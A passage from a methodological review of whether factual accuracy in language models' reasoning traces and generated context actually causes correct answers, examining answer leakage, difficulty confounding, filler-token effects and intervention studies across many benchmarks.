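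The individual results also don't all follow the pattern in the average. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised one model's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, from 71.2% to 78.4%, but its Knowledge Index fell from 59.7% to 55.0%. The same trained model had a higher Knowledge Index, 65.9%, on the very difficult MedXpertQA, where it answered 17.8% of the questions correctly. The obvious explanation for the lower accuracy is that MedXpertQA is harder, so comparing the two benchmarks is not good evidence that truer knowledge goes with worse answers.

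The study also covers mathematics but didn't calculate a Knowledge Index for it. It infers that mathematics depends more on reasoning and medicine more on knowledge, partly from which kind of training helped most in each. In mathematics, reward-based training raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 61.7%, while training on worked examples raised it only to 51.9%. These results don't show whether true statements predict correct answers in mathematics.

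A more recent comparison on mathematics problems did find a difference between right and wrong answers, but it counted errors in reasoning rather than false facts. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to find defects in the traces of nemotron-3-super, which answered 80% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition correctly. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per trace with a right answer and 4.86 per trace with a wrong one. But because right answers were four times as common, about 45% of the flagged defects were in traces that reached the right answer.

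### Answer leakage

Answer leakage could also affect all of these comparisons. A statement such as "A yard is three feet" already answers the question of how many feet are in a yard, so checking whether the statement is true is the same as checking whether the answer is correct.

Leakage alone can create a large gap. In this invented case, half of the statements give the answer, and the other half are equally reliable whether the model answers correctly or not.

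| | Behind 600 right answers | Behind 400 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that give the answer | 300, all true | 200, all false |
| Other statements | 300, of which 240 true | 200, of which 160 true |
| Share true overall | 90% | 40% |

The overall gap is 50 points, but among the statements that don't give the answer, 80% are true in both columns.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with leakage in a related problem, measuring whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. An explanation that states the answer makes the prediction trivial. They therefore gave a second model, acting as the observer, the explanation without the question, and classed the explanation as leaking if the observer could still predict the answer. They then measured the benefit of explanations separately for the leaking and non-leaking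 groups and averaged the two results with equal weight, so that the larger group didn't dominate.

By this test, people explaining an answer usually reveal it. About 85% of human-written explanations in a set based on CommonsenseQA leaked the answer, as did about 97% in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These figures are a little too high, because an observer who can't tell the answer will sometimes guess it correctly. With random guessing among three choices, the real shares would be about 78% and 96%.

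Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in an explanation, and their test for it is deliberately broad. "Arachnids have eight legs" would probably count as leaking if the choices were two, six and eight, even though it is the kind of premise that Liu and colleagues wanted. The filter that Gekhman and colleagues apply to reasoning traces is narrower and removes only statements that explicitly connect the answer to the question.

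None of the five comparisons of truth and success separates leaking statements from the rest, and all five contain some.

The clearest case in self-talk is Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, where the generator could use the test question itself as one of its clarification questions. In one story, Austin fights to save Quinn, who dies on the operating table. Asked why Austin did this, GPT-2-era models could produce "Austin did this because they wanted to keep him alive", which restates the correct answer. Shwartz and colleagues excluded such cases when crowd workers judged helpfulness, but they don't mention excluding them from the truth ratings. The harmful clarifications labelled "correct", which are the likely source of the 12%, by definition led to an acceptable answer.

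Liu and colleagues broke their own rule against demonstrations that state the answer. The sentence about the yard is one of their five demonstrations for NumerSense, so GPT-3 had an example of leakage to copy. The instructions for the human judges also include a statement that leaks the answer. The question asks how many days a week someone takes the subway to work, the statement gives the answer, five, and the instructions label it helpful because it directly supports the answer.

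Their results also show that leaked answers can raise accuracy without any background knowledge. They had GPT-3 write 20 short answers to each question and gave T5 these instead of statements. The short answers raised T5's accuracy on the NumerSense development questions from 67.5% to 73.0%, about half of the rise to 78.0% with full statements. On CommonsenseQA, T5 scored higher with the short answers (51.8%) than with the statements (47.3%).

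In Ye and Durrett's study, the explanations leak the answer by design. In a typical AdvHotpot demonstration, the explanation is that Keith Murdoch founded a news agency and was born in 1885, and the answer is 1885. The last sentence of the explanation contains the answer, so a model that writes the wrong year there will usually give the wrong year afterwards. This is probably why only three of InstructGPT's 155 right answers came with a non-factual explanation. It would be more informative to compare only the earlier sentences, such as the one about who founded the agency.

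Hwang and colleagues' method leaks the correct answer both to the models that write the reference facts and to the judge that decides whether the reasoning applies those facts correctly. For example, one question asks what a nuclear fission reactor does, with "heats water" as the right choice and "generates electricity directly" as a wrong one. The reference facts include the statement that reactors don't generate electricity directly, so any reasoning that defends that wrong choice has to contradict them.

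The effect on precision could be large. When Llama-3-8B answered incorrectly, it applied roughly seven of the eight reference facts. If one of those seven reveals the answer and the model contradicts it, precision falls by about 14 points, compared with a total gap of 17.5 points between the model's right and wrong answers. The 14 points is an upper estimate, because not every list contains a fact that reveals the answer and the judge doesn't always detect a contradiction. In the published reactor example, Llama-3.1-8B chose "generates electricity directly" and still received a precision of 100%.

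The leakage in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* comes from its instructions to GPT-4o for extracting knowledge, which exclude steps that only describe the patient but include inferences and diagnoses. So when an exam question asks for the diagnosis, the step that names it counts as medical knowledge. One extra instruction, to leave out any step that states the final answer, would fix this. The paper could then also report the index separately for right and wrong answers.

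## Testing whether truth itself makes the difference

A hard question can lead a model both to write false statements and to answer wrongly. For example, a model that knows little about an obscure composer will probably get some facts about him wrong and also fail to name his teacher. The false facts then appear alongside a wrong answer, even if correcting them would not fix the answer. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, difficulty, affects both the statements and the answer.

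In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 traces for easy questions and 1,000 for hard ones. It gets 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, whether or not the trace contains a false fact.

| Questions | Clean traces | Right after a clean trace | Hallucinated traces | Right after a hallucinated trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Hard | 300 | 60 (20%) | 700 | 140 (20%) |
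| All | 1,200 | 780 (65%) | 800 | 220 (27.5%) |

The bottom row shows a gap of 37.5 points, but there is no gap among the easy questions or among the hard ones. Clean traces do better overall only because three quarters of them come from easy questions, compared with one in eight of the hallucinated traces.

Questions vary widely in difficulty, so sorting them into a few groups leaves some of the confounding in place. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted competition mathematics problems into three groups by how often a model solved them. In all three, a bad first step was associated with a worse final answer. But the hardest group included every problem the model solved up to a third of the time, so nearly impossible problems were grouped with ones it solved in 30% of attempts. Comparing many attempts at the same question avoids this confounding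 because the question's difficulty is the same for every attempt.

### A hundred traces for each question

Gekhman and colleagues made this within-question comparison using the 100 traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for each of the 2,000 questions. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA Verified and half from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions questions ask who made a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book or whom a person married.

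They first pooled the traces from all questions. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces and 26.4% of hallucinated ones led to a right answer. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. This 38.9-point gap is about as large as the gap in the invented example, where truth had no effect.

For each question, they then calculated the share of clean traces and the share of hallucinated traces that had a right answer. They kept only questions with at least 10 traces of each kind and dropped those where both shares were 0% or both were 100%, since a question that the model always or never gets right can't show a difference.

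Each remaining question becomes a point on a graph, with the clean rate $x$ on the horizontal axis and the hallucinated rate $y$ on the vertical one. A straight line through the points has the form

$$y = a + bx$$

where $a$ is the intercept, the height at which the line meets the vertical axis, and $b$ is the slope. If false facts did no harm and both rates were exact, every point would lie on the diagonal, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The fitted slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the first line passes through the origin, a question with a clean rate of 50% has a hallucinated rate of about 42%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that hallucinated traces are less likely to give a right answer even when difficulty is held fixed.

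### Why a slope below 1 isn't enough

The clean rate can rest on as few as 10 traces. If a model's true rate on a question is 50%, ten traces will yield three or fewer right answers, or seven or more, about a third of the time. So the questions with the highest clean rates include many whose rates are high by chance, and the hallucinated rates on those questions are lower on average. Where the clean rate is low by chance, the hallucinated rate is higher on average. Both effects flatten the line, even if false facts do no harm.

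If truth has no effect, the expected slope is

$$b = \frac{V}{V + N}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true rates across questions and $N$ is the average variance that chance adds to the clean rates. The smaller the number of clean traces, the larger $N$ is and the lower the slope.

The exclusion rule flattens the line a little more. It removes questions that lie on the diagonal at clean rates of 0% and 100%, leaving only those above the diagonal at 0% and those below it at 100%. The table gives the expected slopes when truth has no effect, if the true rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and each question has equal numbers of clean and hallucinated traces.

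| Traces of each kind per question | Slope from chance alone | Slope after the exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If questions had 13 to 15 traces of each kind, chance and the exclusions alone could produce the published slopes, but many questions probably had more.

Chance probably explains part of the slope's distance from 1, but not all of it. How much it explains also depends on how the true rates are spread. Chance would flatten the line more if the rates were bunched around 50% than if they were bunched near 0% and 100%.

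The intercept would help to separate the two explanations. If chance alone flattens the line, the line still crosses the diagonal at the average rate, so with an average of 50%, a slope of 0.84 comes with an intercept of 8%. If false facts do real harm, the line lies below the diagonal on average. If the researchers forced their line through the origin, chance would lower the slope only to about 0.95 even with 10 traces per question, so most of the effect would be real. Gekhman and colleagues discuss the slopes but don't report the intercepts, a margin of error or the number of questions that remained.

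A simpler statistic avoids the problem. Subtract the hallucinated rate $h_q$ from the clean rate $c_q$ for each question, then average over all $Q$ questions:

$$D = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}(c_q - h_q)$$

Chance makes the individual differences unreliable, but it doesn't push their average up or down. The text doesn't report this paired difference either.

Another result in the same paper allows a rough estimate of the effect of truth itself. To test whether choosing traces with true facts improves accuracy, the researchers averaged accuracy over one fixed set of questions, weighting each question equally. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy was 30.2% for all traces that contained facts and 31.3% for those whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, it was 58.4% and 59.8%. These differences of 1.1 and 1.4 points are much smaller than the pooled gaps of 15.0 and 38.9 points.

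These differences understate the harm because the larger group also includes the clean traces. Dividing each difference by the share of traces that weren't clean corrects for this. Judging from the pooled rates, that share is about three quarters on SimpleQA Verified, where the overall accuracy of 30.2% is much closer to the hallucinated rate than to the clean one, and about a third on EntityQuestions. The corrected gaps are roughly 1.5 and 4 points, about a tenth of the pooled gaps.

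This calculation is crude because it mixes averages over traces with averages over questions and treats traces with unsettled facts as hallucinated. It also includes questions that the model always or never gets right, so the gap on the remaining questions must be larger. Still, difficulty seems to explain most of the pooled gap.

Even a reliable within-question gap wouldn't prove that false facts cause wrong answers, since two attempts at a question differ in more than their facts. One attempt at the Nepal question may start with the right dynasty and another with the wrong one, which could determine both the list of kings and the answer. A model may also arrive at a wrong answer early and then generate false facts that fit it. To rule out these explanations, researchers have to change the text themselves and see whether the answer changes.

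### Filler, recalled facts and random sentences

Gekhman and colleagues first removed all the content from each trace, replacing it with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with the filler, and on EntityQuestions from 0.457 to 0.554.

That is about 77% of the gain from real traces on SimpleQA Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions, without a single stated fact.

 

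The likely reason is that more tokens allow more computation. The researchers also tried using the phrase only once, which switches reasoning on without adding much length. Repeating it gave consistently better results, so length itself helps, but only up to a point. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined from 4,096 onwards.

Filler helps other models too, as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports for questions that require adding two recalled numbers.

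Kimi K2's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6% with 50 counting tokens, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots. The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on exam and science questions from filler symbols such as spaces and full stops, but long runs of a special padding token made three of the four models much worse.

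Content matters too, especially when the model gets many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts is right, and filler never matched real traces. They then ran the Nepal test on every question, comparing the list of recalled facts with filler of similar length. The facts did considerably better, with reasoning on or off. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with the list worked equally well and used far fewer tokens.

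The list might still hint at the answer, because the filter keeps facts that mention the answer without linking it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all, the benefit shrank, but the facts still helped more than the filler. This experiment is good evidence that related facts help, but it doesn't test whether they have to be true, because the lists contained whatever the model had recalled, true or false.

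Liu and colleagues ran their random-sentence control on all four benchmarks. They also tried plain continuations of the question, which tend to stay near its topic. UnifiedQA, in the table, is T5 trained further on question answering.

| Benchmark and answering model | No statement | Random sentences | Continuations | Generated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense, T5 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
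| CommonsenseQA, T5 | 39.9% | 21.8% | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA | 85.2% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, Unicorn | 69.9% | 70.4% | 70.9% | 72.4% |
| QASC, T5 | 48.2% | 49.4% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| QASC, UnifiedQA | 81.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% | 84.0% |

Random sentences raised accuracy by 1.2 points at most and lowered it sharply in one case, so adding text before the question does little good by itself. Continuations produced about three quarters of T5's gain on QASC but less than a third of its gain on NumerSense. QASC may mostly require text on the right topic, while a question about a number needs a more specific statement. This comparison also doesn't isolate truth, because a random sentence can be true but irrelevant to the question.

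### Swapping a true fact for a false one

None of these experiments replaces a true fact with a false one and leaves everything else alone. A direct test would start with a true statement that doesn't give the answer, such as "Bats feed their young on milk", and change one detail to make it false. The answering model would then answer the question many times with each version. The effect of truth on question $q$ is

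$$\Delta_q = P(\text{right} \mid q, \text{true statement}) - P(\text{right} \mid q, \text{false statement})$$

Difficulty cancels out, because both terms concern the same question.

Changing "milk" to "insects" makes the statement false, but it also removes the support for "mammal", and either change could lower accuracy. Another false version, such as "Bats feed their young on milk for ten years", would help separate these effects because it still points to a mammal. If accuracy fell with that version too, falsehood itself would be lowering it. If accuracy fell only with the insects version, the model's answers would depend on what the statement implies, whether or not the statement is true.

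The test also needs a harmless rewording, to show how often any edit changes the answer. It should include questions that the model gets wrong unaided as well as ones it gets right. The surrounding wording also has to match across versions, because it can affect whether a falsehood persists in the answer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a falsehood persisted in Minerva-7B's answers when the question took it for granted and asked about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", but not when the prompt asserted it openly and then asked for the truth.

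Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained a generator to add statements from memory to an incomplete set of retrieved facts, while keeping a separate answering model unchanged. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. But the experiment compared adding statements with adding none, and the training rewarded any addition that led to a right answer, whether or not the addition was true.

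### False facts in traces and prompts

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting hints into the reasoning traces of three models reliably changed their answers across 45,000 samples. Tests that insert a background fact instead of the answer are harder to find.

Liao and colleagues came close to testing whether truth itself makes the difference. They gave models their own correct reasoning as an opening step, either intact or with one number changed by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 94.8% of the problems with the correct number and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The two versions differed only in that number, but it was the answer to the problem, so the models may have just repeated it.

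The hints in *SemVerBench* (2026), a test on the rules for matching software versions, also stated an answer. On a set of especially hard questions, a correct hint raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet from 67% to 97%, while a tentatively worded wrong hint rarely misled the models.

In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) put false equations in the prompts for problems that each model had already solved. Accuracy fell by 12.64% (GPT-4o-mini) to 65.70% (Mixtral-8×7B) of its original level, and by 10.02% to 72.20% even with an instruction to correct any errors. The researchers made the false equations by altering true ones, but compared them only with a prompt that contained no equations. A third condition with the true equations would have isolated the effect of falsehood.

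Harmless insertions reduce accuracy much less than errors do, at least in small models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found that small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when a chain of reasoning contained arithmetic errors, but only 0–6% when it contained superfluous steps. The errors themselves must therefore account for most of the loss, although a wrong sum isn't the same as a false background fact.

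von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did insert false facts, in this case invented mathematical ones, into the traces of nine open reasoning models. The models usually recovered, as they did from unrelated Wikipedia text. But the researchers used only problems that all nine models had solved, and they counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of eight continuations were right. A fall from eight right answers to five wouldn't affect that score.

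Jia and Mu (2026) tested harder questions in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took chains of reasoning that had led to right answers, corrupted one step, cut off the rest and had the model continue. They used five kinds of change, including negating a factual claim, asserting a wrong answer and ruling out the right one. On MMLU, Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 22.3% of cases, ranging from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Negating a claim did the least damage of the five. The range across subjects suggests that tests on easy problems understate the harm. But right answers on hard subjects are probably also less stable, so a harmless edit might have changed some of them too.

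The rate varied even more between models, from 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.7% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the DeepSeek model, Jia and Mu altered the explanation that follows the trace, when the answer was probably already fixed, so the low rate may not mean that false facts in a trace are harmless to reasoning models.

Tu and colleagues replaced true statements with false ones, but the statements were irrelevant, and the models reading them were judging answers, not producing them. The direction of the effect also differed between judges. GPT-4o accepted more answers when the statements at the start of the chain were false (23.4%) than when they were true (18.4%), while Qwen3-8B accepted more when they were true.

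The closest existing test comes from chemistry. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) edited traces in which a model had correctly named a functional group, a small part of a molecule such as a carboxylic acid. They replaced the name with that of a wrong group or, as a harmless comparison, with a synonym. For Chem-R, a model trained for chemistry, the false name turned 7% of 4,950 right answers wrong, and the synonym 2.3%. The falsehood itself therefore accounts for about 5 percentage points. Across models and tasks, false names turned between 1% and 11% of right answers wrong.

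The same change did far more harm in the question than in the trace. Among 669 answers tested both ways, a wrong group spoiled 41.3% when it was in the question and 5.1% when it was in the trace. Truth didn't predict success here. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score for invented groups was 6.4 in traces with right answers and 6.8 in traces with wrong ones.

False background facts could matter more than this, because a question about the kings of Nepal doesn't list the kings, so the model can't reread it to correct a mistake. Li and colleagues found an equally weak effect for claims the model had worked out itself, but those claims were still about a molecule that the question described. They also started only from right answers, so their test can't show how often correcting a false claim would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

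## Explaining right answers from false statements and wrong answers from true ones

In Li and colleagues' chemistry experiment, 93% of Chem-R's right answers stayed right when the trace contained a false name. Right answers that follow false statements have several unrelated causes, as do wrong answers that follow true ones. We can't tell how a particular false statement affected an answer without working out which cause applies.

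### Statements that help the model but not a person

Crowd workers rated only the self-talk clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, but on average they found just 40% of these helpful. Shwartz and colleagues then examined a sample that the workers had rated relevant but unhelpful.

| Why the clarification didn't seem helpful | Share |
|---|---|
| It answered an unhelpful clarification question | 53.33% |
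| It was true but didn't help | 20% |
| It was false | 16.67% |
| It helped a little, but the workers found it too trivial | 10% |
| Nobody could have answered the original question | 10% |

The shares add up to 110%, so some clarifications must have had two labels. All five shares are multiples of one thirtieth, which would be consistent with 33 labels on 30 clarifications. Only one in six clarifications was labelled false, so falsehood explains little of their unhelpfulness.

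Shwartz and colleagues suggest that these clarifications still raised the model's score by adding "relevant lexical cues". The answering model picks the choice whose text is most predictable. If a clarification mentions teaching, the choice "teach courses" becomes easier to predict, whether or not what the clarification says about teaching is true. Even garbled text can have this effect. For a task about sharpening a pencil, XLNet generated a clarification that began "The properties of a you sharpen a pencil", and the answering model then chose correctly.

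The scoring formula can also change the answer without any cue, because it averages the loss over all the tokens. Suppose the text with choice A has 20 tokens and a total loss of 80 bits, while the text with choice B has 30 tokens and a total loss of 114 bits. The model picks B, which has the lower average loss (3.8 bits per token against 4.0). Adding the same ten-token clarification to both, at 1 bit per token, lowers A's average to 90/30 = 3.0 and B's to 124/40 = 3.1, so the model switches to A. The switch happens because the ten easy tokens lower the average of the shorter text more.

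Nobody knows how often this happened in self-talk, but the results on PIQA, the physical benchmark, suggest that it may have happened there. The gains below are averages over all the answering models.

| Source of the clarifications | Judged true | Judged helpful | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMeT | 62% | 28% | 3.77 |
| ConceptNet | 44% | 6% | 4.07 |
| GPT-2, compressed version | 24% | 14% | 3.61 |
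| Original GPT | 0% | 5% | 4.01 |
| Google Ngrams | Not shown | Not shown | 4.36 |

On PIQA, the original GPT produced no clarification that the workers accepted as true, though its sample may have been as small as 20. It still raised accuracy slightly more than COMeT did. The largest gain came from Google Ngrams, a collection of phrases of up to five words that aren't full sentences. The gains on PIQA are therefore hard to attribute to truth. On CommonsenseQA, the language models' clarifications were true more often than on any other task, but all eight models lowered accuracy, by 3 to 4 points.

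### Errors in the needed fact and errors beside it

A false statement can also be harmless because the answer doesn't depend on the false part. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question asking who wrote the song "The Glory of Love". LLaMA's background text correctly named Billy Hill but made mistakes when listing recordings of the song, and the answer was still right. FLAN-T5's text wrongly named Irving Berlin as the writer, and the answer was Irving Berlin.

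The error in FLAN-T5's text is critical, meaning it concerns the fact needed for the answer, while the errors in LLaMA's text are incidental. But in this example the critical fact is the answer itself, so the example shows answer leakage as much as the effect of truth. A question about the birthplace of the song's writer would be more informative, because naming the wrong writer could then lead to a wrong answer without the text stating that answer.

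The broader claim in the paper's abstract, that lower factuality "does not significantly hinder downstream tasks", rests on comparing generated text with retrieved text. LLaMA was the answering model throughout. For the Google queries, validity is an automatic score for whether the answer agrees with the known one. The conversations have no single right reply, so validity there measures only whether evidence supports the reply.

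| Source of the text | Text supported, queries | Validity, queries | Validity, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 97.78% | 36.86% | 61.52% |
| LLaMA | 94.20% | 42.00% | 63.50% |
| ChatGPT | 83.63% | 43.35% | 59.76% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.40% | 32.47% | 56.97% |

On the queries tested, LLaMA and ChatGPT wrote text that was less factual than the passages the retrieval system found, but it led to better answers. Retrieved passages often don't address the question. For example, when asked what we call rain, sleet or snow with a lot of acid in it, the system found an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the resulting answer was "icy rain" instead of "acid rain".

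Comparing models of different sizes further supports the claim. Text from the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA was much less factual than text from the 65-billion version, but its validity was only slightly lower (40.2% against 42.0%). Text from the 3-billion FLAN-T5 was about as factual as the smaller LLaMA's, but its validity was only 32.4%. The overall share of supported text therefore doesn't explain the gap in validity between these two models. FLAN-T5's errors may more often have been critical.

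However, FLAN-T5 had the least factual text and the worst answers on both tasks. When Chen and colleagues compared individual texts, factuality was the only measured property of the generated ones that correlated significantly with validity, with a Somers' D of 0.15 on the queries and 0.24 on the conversations. The values for relevance were −0.02 and 0.09.

These associations are weak. With no ties, a D of 0.15 means that the more factual of two texts goes with the better answer 57.5% of the time, and a D of 0.24 means 62%. The 0.24 may be inflated, since a reply in a conversation often repeats the background text and the same automatic checker judges both. When the generators are analyzed separately on the queries, the correlation between factuality and validity was 0.23 for FLAN-T5, 0.22 for ChatGPT and 0.09 for LLaMA. Relevance was also significantly correlated with validity for ChatGPT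 (0.13) and FLAN-T5 (−0.16), so more relevant text from FLAN-T5 tended to go with worse answers. Statements like "Irving Berlin", which is on topic but false, could cause this.

For retrieved text the pattern reverses, with correlations of 0.19 for relevance and 0.04 for factuality. Nearly all the retrieved text was true, so factuality hardly varied, and its low correlation doesn't show that truth is unimportant there.

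Generated text can lead to more correct answers than retrieved text even when its errors lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly after a true and relevant text, 30% after a true but irrelevant one, and 20% after a relevant but false one. With a retrieval system whose texts are all true but only half relevant, the model would answer 50% correctly. With a generator whose texts are all relevant but 15% false, it would answer 62.5% correctly, even though each false text lowers its chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore supports using generated text where retrieval works badly, but not ignoring errors in that text. They acknowledge in their results section that factual errors do hinder the answers.

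### Errors that never reach the answer

A reasoning model can also write something false and then drop it. In the traces that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of faulty steps never reached the final answer, 14.4% contributed to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a correct one.

For these figures, a Gemini model judged only whether each step labelled "Reasoning" followed from the steps before it. It didn't check the steps labelled "Fact", which contain the recalled knowledge, so we can't tell from this study how often false facts go unused.

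The researchers inspected 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had switched to a different approach, in 10 it had noticed and corrected the error, and in 3 it had rejected the assumption behind it. Two errors were irrelevant to the problem, and in the last 3 cases the automatic labelling had missed a connection. Traces contained an average of 19.1 small checks made in the middle of the work and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. Where the model explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements. In addition, 20% of the replacements contributed to a right answer, compared with 5% of the original steps.

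These percentages are less certain than they appear. They are unweighted averages over three models and two benchmarks. Pooling all 8,134 flagged errors instead gives 82.8% unused, 6.0% behind right answers and 11.2% behind wrong answers. The researchers checked 153 flagged errors and found that 30 were not errors. A sound step that leads to a right answer but is flagged by mistake would count towards the 6.0%, so false alarms could account for much of that group. Relabelling one set of traces with GPT-5.1 hardly changed the unused share (89.3% to 89.7%), but the share behind right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2% and the share behind wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

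Even a small share of errors can make many answers wrong. On GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, the model QwQ-32B made about 17 flagged errors per trace. Only 11.2% of them contributed to a wrong answer, but that is nearly two per trace.

*PHRBench* (2026) examines how models handle a false premise they are given. A response can accept the premise, avoid it or correct it, and each can lead to a right or a wrong answer. The benchmark pairs each of 460 science and coding questions with one true addition, and has 3,900 false additions in total. Each false addition changes one element, and none gives away the answer. This is closer than the chemistry experiment to directly replacing true background with false.

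Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 points lower when the added statements were false than when they were true. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%, though its responses averaged only about 45 tokens, which left little room for correction. Models relatively rarely corrected a false statement and then answered correctly, so many of the other right answers probably came from models that accepted the false premise or worked around it.

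*PHRBench* also reports that larger models lose more accuracy within several families. In the Qwen2.5 family, this is mostly because larger models start with higher accuracy. The loss grows from 4.0 points for the smallest model to 8.0 for the largest, but it is about 15% of starting accuracy at every size. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the proportional loss also grows with size. Some of the false additions misreport the conditions of the problem, which changes the question itself, so the 7.7-point figure overstates the effect of false background knowledge alone. The premises also come from the researchers rather than the model.

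### The right option for the wrong reason

On a multiple-choice exam, it is easy to pick the right answer without being able to explain it. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, on diagnostic picture quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But 35.5% of its right answers, or about 29% of all its answers, came with a flawed explanation, mostly because it had misread the picture.

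Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, asked four small open models for a one-sentence reason for or against every option in questions from the Spanish medical residency exam. A larger model then compared the reasons with physicians' published comments. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the right answers came with a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. The models' confidence did not help identify these answers.

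One unsound reason is enough to put an answer in this group. If the judge graded three wrong options per question and the errors were independent, only 5% to 15% of the individual reasons would be unsound. The judge also had to mark vague or irrelevant reasons as wrong, so not every reason marked wrong is false. Many of these errors are probably incidental, since a model that identifies the right option can choose it without a good argument against the others.

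That reason doesn't apply to an example in *InfiMed2* (2026), a paper on a medical model. One version of the model chose the right option but attributed the mechanism to a functional lack of vitamin B12 and wrongly treated both drugs as inhibitors of the same enzyme. These false claims made up its whole explanation, so the model probably reached the option some other way.

A model can make false statements and still answer correctly in many other ways. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists cues that can give away the right option in medical picture questions, including its length, its grammar and the implausibility of the alternatives. These cues can point a model to the answer just as self-talk's word cues do. In a manual review of explanations, *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found models that chose correctly without access to the picture but hallucinated what was in it. When Fernandez-de-Retana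 and colleagues withheld the pictures from two models, or swapped in pictures from other questions, accuracy didn't change. If a model doesn't need the picture to answer, describing it falsely should have little effect on accuracy.

### True statements behind wrong answers

Wrong answers after true statements are just as varied. Shwartz and colleagues sorted the clarifications that had spoiled a right answer into eight types.

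| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A definition of "a good time", for a question about seating a baby in a restaurant |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical | "Cameron felt they were doing, but then he realized that" |
| Relevant but not enough | A fair description of autism, for a puzzle about which of two women believed that vaccines make children autistic |
| Factually incorrect | A claim that Derrick wants to go to work with "them", when it is William who wants to join Derrick's company |
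| Correct | "Suffering from unrequited love", which supports another acceptable answer |
| Restating the question | Billy wants to do something fun, for a question about why Billy set aside time for fun |
| Wrong sense of a word | Brotherhood as a student fraternity, for a text about brotherhood in Islam |
| Faulty question | The question is wrong or lacks necessary information |

Most of the harmful clarifications were irrelevant, nonsensical, or relevant but insufficient. Only one of the eight types is defined as being false, so a perfect fact-checker would accept many clarifications of the other types. It would accept the brotherhood example, which states that you are likely to find both brotherhood and alcohol in a fraternity house. That claim is reasonable, but the question was what happened after Islam became popular in a region, and the choices included drinking.

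The mix also depends on the benchmark. CommonsenseQA and Social IQa produced many alternative correct answers, while WinoGrande produced none because each of its puzzles has only one correct answer.

Recording each kind of failure separately, as Yu and colleagues propose, helps when the reasoning is long. Their scheme distinguishes unsupported premises, invalid inferences, later steps that reuse an error, and a mismatch between the visible reasoning and the answer. When the statements are true but the answer is wrong, no premise is false, so the cause must be one of the other failures or something the reasoning left out.

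Medical reviews describe wrong answers that don't require false medical information. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* uses the category "reasoning error despite factual accuracy". In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a review of DeepSeek-R1, the model diagnosed a vomiting newborn with a blocked duodenum because the case matched the textbook picture, although the timing didn't fit. In another case, it chose surgery for a blocked limb artery and skipped the anticoagulant that should come first.

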